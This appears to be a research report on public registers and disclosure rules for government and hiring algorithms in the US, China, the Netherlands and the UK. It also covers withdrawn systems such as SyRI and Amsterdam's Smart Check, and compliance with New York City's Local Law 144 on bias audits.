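American agencies had a legal duty to report several years before British departments did, and at first many neglected it. One study found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published the required inventories. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. Das and colleagues, who cite both findings, linked entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. Theirs is the closest study so far of what happens to the same systems under a compulsory register.

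The number of entries rose from 2,133 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Das and colleagues could match 1,332 of the 2025 entries to an entry from 2024. Filing certainly rose, but nobody can say how much of the growth reflects better compliance.

Agencies also left fewer required answers blank. In 2024, about one in five entries that had to state whether the agency or a contractor had built the system did not do so. In 2025, the share was under 3%. The share of entries that named the type of AI technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025, after a fixed list of options replaced free text. But the answers became less specific. Ticking "classical machine learning" is easier than describing a particular method, and it gives a specialist less information.

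Agencies sometimes answered more questions without giving more information. Among entries that had to list the demographic variables in their model, the share that left the field blank fell from 57.6% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025. But the number that named such variables, such as age or sex, also fell, from 65 to 36. Many agencies instead wrote a general assurance that whatever they used complied with the law.

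The White House's budget office, which runs the inventory, repeatedly redesigned the form, which had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, after a new administration had replaced its predecessor's AI policy. The 2025 form dropped a question on whether a system's documentation, such as its performance figures, was available for review. In 2024, complete documentation was reported for only 17.2% of entries. The 2025 form also dropped a question on whether the system could act without direct human involvement.

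In the American inventory, common commercial software moved to a separate file, where each agency stated once whether it used AI for tasks such as summarising long reports. The share of agencies that reported using it for such summaries rose from 39.0% to 86.7%, no doubt partly because ticking one box was less work than writing an entry for each use. Microsoft Copilot was named by 37 of 45 agencies, but they did not have to give details of their data or oversight. The American inventory and the British register both contain almost no description of the most widespread kind of government AI.

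### Forty-four uses that left the top category

Agencies classify their own uses of AI, and the classification determines how much they must disclose. In 2024 an agency had to label a use "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if the AI's output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to critical services. The 2025 rules merged the two labels into "high-impact", defined by the same kinds of effect. Agencies had to answer the questions on testing, staff training, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses.

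Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had placed in one or both of the top categories in 2024 and found 44 of them, about one in six, outside the top category in 2025.

| Classification in 2025 | Uses | What the agency then had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | Testing, training, monitoring and appeals, if the system was in use |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | A written justification for the judgement |
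| Not high-impact | 28 | Nothing |

Agencies had to give the least explanation for the largest change, which was moving a use straight to "not high-impact". They gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved this way, including all of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Where the rules did require a justification, agencies often reused one. The inventory had 110 entries in the middle category, counting those with no match in the previous year. Of these, 109 had a justification, but only 69 of the texts were distinct. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, restating the official definition in the negative. One of those entries was LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had labelled rights-impacting in 2024. It described the tool's outputs identically in both years. In 2024 it left the impact assessment question blank, and in 2025 the question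 no longer applied.

Other agencies gave more substantial reasons. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that one system's results could serve only as investigative leads and could not determine any enforcement action. That might justify the lower label, but outsiders can't judge whether it does because the department did not explain how analysts weigh a match. The test leaves room for this argument, because an agency can nearly always say that a person makes the final decision. British officials would find that argument harder to make, because the British scope test expressly includes tools that sort or score cases.

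Agencies also labelled similar systems differently. PATTERN, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not. Both entries describe recidivism scores as the output, so at least one classification is hard to defend.

None of this proves that agencies changed labels to avoid the questions. Some uses may have changed, and some agencies may have been overcautious in 2024. Most uses kept their classification, and some probably moved the other way. Of the 1,045 matched uses that had been in neither top category, 902 were labelled "not high-impact" in 2025 and the other 143 were not. Das and colleagues used only the public entries and did not interview the officials who chose the labels.

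Keeping a system in the top category could also require little of an agency. An agency that wanted to avoid the questions could leave them blank instead of changing the label. Of the deployed high-impact entries in 2025, 102 (44.9%) had no answer to the question about potential impacts, and 94 of those came from Veterans Affairs. Only 18.1% reported established training for the system's operators.

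### Whether any agency stopped using a system

Hurricane Score, a tool the Department of Homeland Security used in case reviews, is the best candidate for a change in conduct. A wrong score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In 2024 the department listed two dangers, false positives and bias, and said there was an established process for contesting the outcome. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin as a feature, and said the law did not allow an appeal. In July 2026 it retired Hurricane Score and three other uses, according to a news report that Das and colleagues cite.

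The retirements came three months after an April 2026 deadline for agencies to put risk-management practices in place for high-impact AI. That timing is consistent with the rules having made the department choose between fixing a system and dropping it. But agencies also retire software because it works badly, a contract ends or priorities change, and the cited account does not establish why these systems were retired. Even if the rules were responsible, the department may have been responding to the duty to manage risks rather than the duty to publish.

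Veterans Affairs responded differently to the same deadline, completing its risk-management answers for most uses and moving the others into categories that did not require them. The inventory does not show whether completing the answers involved real work, such as testing a previously untested system, or only filling in the form.

Earlier records are of little help because agencies overwrite them. In 2024 Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, from laboratory results to social history, and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's features. A year later it left the data questions blank, with no indication that the system had changed. Whether a system's entry improved depended mostly on which agency wrote it. The Justice Department supplied most of the new answers the study found. On whether a system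 had the required security approval, it supplied 105 of the 110 new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 of the 89 that disappeared.

Das and colleagues note that an answer can disappear for four reasons: the budget office removed the question, the agency reclassified the use, the agency left the field blank, or the use itself changed. Only the last is a change in how the government uses AI, and a reader of the latest inventory cannot tell which reason applies. They recommend permanent identifiers, a stated reason for every reclassification, and files that show old answers beside new ones. They expect the same problem in Canada, where a second register is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first.

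Of the 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, only 26 had to report on impact assessments in both years. Seventeen of those had an answer each time, and the other nine had an answer in 2024 but a blank in 2025. The group is too small to show that oversight declined, and the budget office had changed the question's answer options in between, but there is no sign that repeated reporting made agencies more forthcoming.

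### China: filing as permission to operate

In China the duty to register falls mainly on companies, and a company that has not filed cannot lawfully launch its service. The system, called *beian* ("filing"), began in 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but do not define those terms. In practice, regulators apply the rules to all AI services open to the public, including foreign ones. Many companies that file are both developers and deployers because they built the chatbot or video feed they offer.

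Pi and colleagues describe demanding filing requirements. A company submits its business licence, the identity and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm, and product details such as monthly active users and protections for young people. It also assesses the security of its own algorithm, using one of seven templates depending on the algorithm's type. Assessments of recommendation systems must address bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those of generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

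A second track, for large generative models, also requires the company to hand over its rules for labelling training data, its lists of blocked keywords and the test questions it uses to evaluate the model. The company then goes through repeated rounds of in-person consultation and testing with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for these rounds. Since 2025 a national safety standard has set the requirements for this track.

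Companies must report changes within ten working days. Those that don't file risk fines and forced removal from the market, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal charges. Some app stores also enforce the rule by removing apps that did not comply and requiring a filing number before listing new ones.

The Chinese public sees very little of what companies submit. The regulator periodically releases a Word document that lists each approved algorithm's name, category, company, product, main purpose and filing number. The lists are not searchable online, so researchers have to download and combine them. A user can learn that a chatbot has a filing number, but not how it did in testing or which keywords it blocks.

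By November 2025 the lists held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other organisations. The first lists, in August 2022, were short, but the number of entries rose sharply from mid-2023, when rules for generative AI extended the duty to register and the industry was booming. Generative AI accounts for nearly 88% of all entries. Of the filers, 76% have registered only one algorithm, while Tencent has registered 33 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has registered 23.

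Several local governments also reward companies for successful registrations, and Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan for each algorithm. Some companies may therefore have filed for algorithms that they would not otherwise have registered, or split one product into several filings. The count of 5,822 reflects both the threat of exclusion and the rewards, and does not show which had more effect.

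This system is the most likely of the three to have changed companies' behaviour. Companies must have keyword lists and test sets in order to submit them, and a regulator that can refuse permission can demand changes before launch. But Pi and colleagues say they do not assess whether the registers work. They could not observe how regulators verify the submissions, and they doubt that the authorities have the capacity to check so much technical detail. The public lists also omit services that companies changed during consultation or abandoned, so outsiders cannot see the cases that would best show an effect.

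Any effect would also be hard to attribute to disclosure, because the Chinese rules require companies to take particular precautions and the state uses filing to check that they have. A company that builds a keyword filter because the regulator will refuse approval without one is obeying a licensing rule, and would probably build it even if the regulator never published a list.

### Unreviewed, self-classified and approval-based registers

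The three systems differ most in who can contradict the deployer. In the UK, nobody formally does. In the US, auditors sometimes do after publication, but the questions an agency must answer still depend on the label it chooses. In China, a regulator can do so before the service launches.

| | UK: unreviewed | US: self-classified | China: approval-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Central departments and bodies that serve the public | Federal agencies | Companies with AI services open to the public |
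| Who decides how far the duty reaches | The department | The agency, whose label sets the questions | The regulator, under broad criteria |
| Outside check | None required | Occasional audits | Review before launch |
| Cost of not filing | A question during spending approval | Critical audits and press reports | No lawful launch, fines, removal from app stores |
| What the public sees | Both tiers, on a searchable site | Spreadsheets without permanent identifiers | Six basic facts for each algorithm |
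| Entries | About 6 in May 2024, 125 in April 2026 | 710 in 2023, 3,611 in 2025 | 5,822 by November 2025 |

These entry counts all rose after the duty took hold, most clearly in Britain, where they had been flat for two years. They can't be used to judge which system works best, because a Chinese entry can be a video app's ranking algorithm and a British one a weather supercomputer. The early American inventories show that half the agencies may file nothing when a legal duty is the only pressure on them. Filing seems to need someone whose job is to get it done, whether a small team that helps departments write records or a regulator that can keep a product off the market.

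Compulsory registration did much less to improve what the records contain. British records give more detail than the law requires, but nobody verifies them. American agencies filled in more fields, but their answers were vaguer. Chinese companies give a lot of information to the regulator, which publishes almost none of it. The theory of targeted transparency assumes that people who read disclosures will put pressure on the discloser, but in China that pressure comes almost entirely from officials.

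There is still almost no evidence about how deployers' conduct changed. The most specific event in any of the three countries is the Department of Homeland Security's retirement of four systems, and the inventory does not record why. Unlike the drinking-water studies, the studies of these three registers have no record of how deployers tested, supervised or abandoned their systems before registration became compulsory, so further growth in the number of entries cannot show whether the duties changed any of that.

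## What officials say changed, and what made governments withdraw systems

Register entries leave out what officials did while writing them, such as finding a fault, arguing about the legal basis or changing a setting, but a few researchers have asked the officials about this. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 people in the Netherlands and an analysis of 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public bodies that publish registers, and the others came from oversight authorities and outside watchdogs, which are expected to use the registers.

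Nieuwenhuizen found that public bodies disclose selectively and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs find the registers useful at present. Both findings support the critics of the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. But her interviews also pointed to a possible disciplining effect inside the organisations. She concluded that the registers do little for transparency but are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the bodies that fill them in. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) interprets her study as showing that the exercise leads organisations to take stock of their algorithms, identify risks and make sure that safeguards are in place.

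*AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) reported an earlier stage of the research, based on 20 interviews. Only six were with managers responsible for registers, so the evidence from inside the organisations was still limited. One interviewee mainly wanted to know whether an algorithm was running at all, and another wanted to know what regular checks it had and when its use would end. A third recalled that the register had begun as a way for citizens to verify that the government was not discriminating unlawfully, and said this aim had since become so diluted that it was impossible to tell what information it required.

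One interviewee said that openness lets people see that civil servants do their job properly, and added, "I think this disciplining effect would also apply to algorithms". The researchers labelled the remark "Panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. The effect described is closer to the "telltale heart" effect than to discipline that comes from preparing an entry. The remark was also a conjecture, and Nieuwenhuizen herself calls the effect "potential".

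### How preparing an entry could change an office

Martijn van Vliet, who worked for the Dutch police, studied six Dutch government organisations and interviewed their legal and ethical advisers, project managers and policy makers. *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers* (van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard process for registering algorithms, based on the six cases. Van Vliet's 2023 presentation divides the process into the six steps listed below. The last column is an inference about how each step could discipline an office, and the presentation does not measure such effects.

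| Step | What staff do | How it could change conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Find out which algorithms the organisation runs | Managers learn of systems that nobody supervised |
| Risk classification | Judge each system's impact on citizens and its use of data | A risky system gets more attention |
| Internal registration | Collect the documentation in one place | A missing test, owner or legal basis comes to light |
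| Review | Rewrite the text for the public and consider whether readers could use it to game the system | A colleague asks the questions an outsider would ask |
| Publication | Post the entry on the organisation's own site or the national register | Staff expect outsiders to read it |
| Maintenance | Keep the entry current until the system ends | Staff look at the system again when it changes |

Suppose a city's benefits department uses a formula written by a former employee to choose which files to check. Staff find the formula while compiling the inventory. A lawyer asks which law allows the department to use an applicant's neighbourhood, and nobody can name one. The register requires a responsible owner, so a manager has to take responsibility for the formula and removes the neighbourhood rather than defend its use. The published entry then describes only the corrected formula.

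This can only happen if registration starts early enough. Van Vliet found that some people in the six organisations saw the register as "just an endpoint", while others saw it as "a governance mechanism". An office that leaves registration until after launch will probably just describe what it has already built.

Several of these organisations may have been preparing for a legal duty. In 2022, written answers to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, described a compulsory register as in preparation. In 2024, van Vliet and colleagues wrote that Dutch public bodies would have to publish information about their algorithms. If officials took inventory because they expected a legal duty, they may have put in less effort after the government declined to legislate in September 2025. The interviews predate that decision, so they can't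 show whether this happened.

### Three accounts from inside

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets, which enforces competition and consumer law, has 15 algorithms in the national register. Kari Spijker, its specialist in algorithm governance, said in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026) that registering had "compelled" staff to ask what they defined as an algorithm and prompted them to update and expand their internal list. Staff reword details in the entries that could undermine the authority's supervision of companies.

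The interview appeared on a government site that promotes the register, and its examples are about lists and definitions. Spijker does not name any algorithm that the authority changed or dropped. The authority had also set up a taskforce on data and algorithms in early 2023, about a year before it started registering, so it might have done some of this work anyway.

Rotterdam's own evaluation is more critical. *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* ("working on responsible algorithmisation"; Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023) examined the city's rules for algorithms about a year and a half after they took effect. By July 2023 the city's internal register listed 33 applications, seven of them high-risk. Its public register listed six, of which one was high-risk and five were low-risk. That fits Nieuwenhuizen's finding of selective disclosure, although the city expected to publish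 six more applications soon.

Rotterdam's staff had done 34 risk assessments and completed four of the more thorough human rights assessments. But awareness across the organisation was still insufficient, and staff had recorded little of their extensive work. They also needed to follow up more strictly on the actions the human rights assessments called for. To find new algorithms, the city's experts relied heavily on a procedure that some departments hardly knew. The city had 33 internal entries and six public ones, so whatever staff learned from taking inventory was mostly about systems the public could not look up. A duty to keep an internal list might have taught them as much.

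The form limits what officials can discover by filling it in. de Troya and colleagues studied the register entry for a tool that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to decide who is eligible for welfare. The tool applies the written law through programmed rules. Eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations helped to map the tool and the controls around it. The mapping exposed hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, including the denial of benefits, a decline in the system's performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. The entry covered the legal basis, the data, the caseworkers' role and the complaints procedure, so an official could have completed it conscientiously without noticing those hazards.

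British police saw disclosure largely as a matter of reputation. For *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, Oswald, Chambers and colleagues interviewed people from across UK policing and from police technology companies while the government was piloting the standard. They concluded that it gave forces a chance to earn trust by showing that they use technology competently. Interviewees worried that the public would misjudge an algorithm's dangers if nobody compared it with current methods. That worry is reasonable, since Amsterdam found bias in its caseworkers' choices as well as in its model. But a force that registers tools to show competence has a reason to start with its best ones, and it can do so without changing any of them.

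In all these accounts, the people who report benefits are describing their own work. Staff who run a register have more reason to believe in it than watchdogs do, and the watchdogs did not find it useful. One person in the 2023 interviews said that organisations wanted a register but did not provide the means or commitment to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture". These studies also did not compare the offices with similar ones that had not registered, although the Netherlands had plenty. Dated records of tests and redesigns from before and after each office registered would be better evidence than people's recollections.

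### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Another way to check whether disclosure changes behaviour is to look at why governments withdrew systems, since withdrawals often leave a record in rulings, council minutes or press reports. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples, searched the press and official documents, and interviewed 23 people for in-depth studies of 12 cases. They counted every factor that contributed to a decision, with an average of 2.4 per system.

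| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
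| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Eighteen of the 61 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, so in those cases the agency may never have used the system. Only ten of the 19 legal actions were lawsuits, complaints and similar challenges, and the other nine were city council votes to ban a technology.

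The list has no category for register entries because the researchers finished collecting cases in September 2020, the month Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers. Their findings about journalism are still relevant, because the press often revealed systems that few people had known about. A register could do that with less effort, and Redden and colleagues recommend that all levels of government contribute to one.

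Governments were sometimes slow to withdraw faulty systems even when the harm was severe and publicly documented. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money, ran for nearly four years, and Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud also ran for years, despite official reviews, press coverage, legal challenges and campaigns. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, by contrast, invited outside experts to review a predictive policing system during its trial and used their findings in deciding to drop it.

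### Four withdrawals and their triggers

The Dutch social affairs ministry's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined data from different government bodies to pick out people who might be committing fraud. It existed from 2014 until 2020, when a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated human rights. The state's secrecy about the risk model contributed to the ruling, because the court objected that nobody could verify how the model worked. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, recalled in a letter to Rotterdam's councillors that the council had discussed SyRI's use in two of the city's neighbourhoods in July 2019, before the ruling.

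The UK Home Office's visa tool sorted applicants into risk categories, partly by nationality. Two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged it in court, and the Home Office agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a judge ruled. The government launched its transparency standard more than a year later.

It is harder to say why Rotterdam stopped using its fraud score, because accounts differ. According to the article that the Pulitzer Center republished, a 2023 investigation by journalists eventually forced the city to suspend the score. But according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*, the city used it only from 2017 to 2021, and the city's own register entry ends in 2022. Either date is before the investigation appeared. An internal bias test cannot have been the trigger either, because the city admitted that it had never run the code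 for one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Rotterdam's conduct probably improved, most likely because of the April 2021 audit by Rekenkamer Rotterdam, whose auditors had examined the city's algorithms themselves. Within days, the union federation and the civil rights group asked the council to halt risk profiling until it was clear whether the practice was lawful, and the city executive accepted all the auditors' recommendations. The city then adopted a consultancy's design for new controls almost unchanged. By March 2022, as a result of the scandal, it had opened a public register that included the fraud score. A second audit, which the council requested, was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

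Amsterdam's Smart Check had a register entry while it ran, so it is the best of the four for examining the effect of disclosure. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the city ended the project because it could not be certain that the model would not discriminate unintentionally. Hans de Zwart, who was advising the city, had recommended earlier that month that it end the project. The project's manager would have preferred about 12 more months of testing. The council agreed to the closure in April 2024.

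The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model performed. The city reported that it seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found no such improvement and calculated that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The disagreement is surprising because the journalists used results that the city had produced for them. They may disagree partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. Both sides agree that the city could not rule out discrimination.

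The people who pressed for an end to Smart Check seem to have learned of it from sources other than the register. De Zwart read the city's documents in February 2023, before the register entry appeared that spring, and the city informed councillors in March. One Lighthouse Reports page dates the newsroom's first records request to January 2023, but its *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the request a few months after the newsroom published its Rotterdam investigation that year. If the later date is right, the register could have helped the reporters, but neither page mentions the register.

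| System | Main trigger | Other pressure | Register entry before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Court ruling | Campaigners and political debate | No |
| Visa-sorting tool, UK, 2020 | Lawsuit, settled before a ruling | Campaigners | No |
| Fraud score, Rotterdam, 2021 or 2022 | Probably the city auditors' report | A union and a civil rights group | Possibly, but only after the audit |
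| Smart Check, Amsterdam, 2023 | The city's own bias test | Welfare recipients, an adviser and councillors | Yes, but no sign that it mattered |

None of the four systems ended because of a leak or, as far as anyone has documented, because of a register entry. But if disclosure does discipline governments, they would mostly withdraw systems quietly, and Redden and colleagues note that it is hard to find out where officials decide against a system. Wieringa and colleagues record one possible example in Rotterdam, where the city stopped developing an algorithm and therefore never finished its human rights assessment. They do not explain whether the assessment had raised a problem or the project had failed for another reason.

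## Compliance checks on New York City's hiring law

Public bodies describe their own systems in the Dutch and British registers. New York City goes further with employers, most of them private companies. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in late 2021, requires them to have an outsider test their hiring software for bias. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Employers must post the results on their websites, so researchers could look for them.

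### Which tools and employers the law covers

*Int. No. 1894-A*, the New York City Council bill that became the law, covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. This includes software used for screening, even when a person makes the final choice.

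The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law would apply to an employer that ranked applicants by a software score for their CV (40%), an interview (30%) and a written test (30%), because the software score has the most weight. If the employer changed the weights to 30%, 40% and 30%, the law would no longer apply, even though the employer would be using the same software and might well hire the same people.

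Under the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at a New York City office, even if attendance is only part-time, and remote jobs associated with one. It does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

### The audit, the notice and the penalties

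An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results in the careers section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

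Employers choose their own auditors without city approval. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Vendors have no duties under the law, although most employers lease their tools and cannot inspect how the tools work.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. At the top rate, one violation a day costs $547,500 a year. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants could owe far more, depending on how the city applies that clause.

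### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit must give an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, the formula is:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

In the department's example, software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) for interview. White applicants have the highest selection rate of any racial group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84.

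Under the long-standing "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The tool in the example is just above that threshold. The four-fifths rule is only a guideline, though, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law.

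A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the same example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

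When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Those shares may have little to do with whom the employer picks. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33.

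Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under this law, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not the department, handles those claims.

### The search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large check. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers verified what the students found and then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

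The study found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the rate. However, the students may have missed some notices and audits. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. They also often gave up searching, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit.

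The researchers declined to call the rate widespread noncompliance, although it looks like it. They listed seven reasons an employer might disclose nothing. The right-hand column below shows how the text of the law and the rule applies to each.

| Reason for the silence | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
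| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it judged wrongly |
| It is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit and is withholding it | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
| It sent its notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the rule requires a clear and conspicuous place |

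An outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and does not have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, and they cannot calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

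Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 answered that the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but two employers with identical software can reach opposite answers, depending on how much weight each says it gives the software's score. One employer published an audit even though it said, in a long disclaimer, that its tool was not covered.

### What the published audits contain

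For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They collected 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. In an industry survey, more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

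The law requires employers to state when they began using a tool, but 86% of the audits omitted the date. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Comparing with a different group can hide a disparity. If three groups have selection rates of 50%, 40% and 35%, the third group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the first group but 0.88 when compared with the second.

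Audits should use data from real applicants, but the rule allows test data when there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so nothing could be learned about the tool from the results. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Several companies' reports, all by the auditor DCI Consulting Group, appeared to contain results from the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit was based on data from the employer that posted it.

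The biggest gap was in applicants' demographic details. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If *s* of the *n* known applicants from a group were selected, and the race or sex of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

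For example, suppose the software selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most-selected group, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.90. If all 50 were Black and the software selected none of them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it had instead selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.27.

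By this method, as many as 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the share fell to 28%.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, a firm that audits hiring tools.

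The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors they used, the data, and how they posted the results. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper.

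The 32 companies the department reviewed came from lists of employers with published audits that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The state's 17 findings are therefore not evidence about the far larger number of employers that had published nothing.

The city relied mostly on complaints to find employers that disclosed nothing. It received two in two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. State auditors tested the city's 311 hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

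A working hotline might not have helped much, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. Applicants have no way to know these details if the employer has posted no audit and sent no notice, so complaints are most likely against employers that have disclosed something.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate all 17 cases fully. It also declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, though these two steps are how it would get evidence of whether violations are widespread.

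The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026 with a larger budget and more staff. In October he set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In September the city won $131.5 million from DoorDash for its delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). That is about 240 times the maximum an employer could owe for violating the hiring law once a day for a year.

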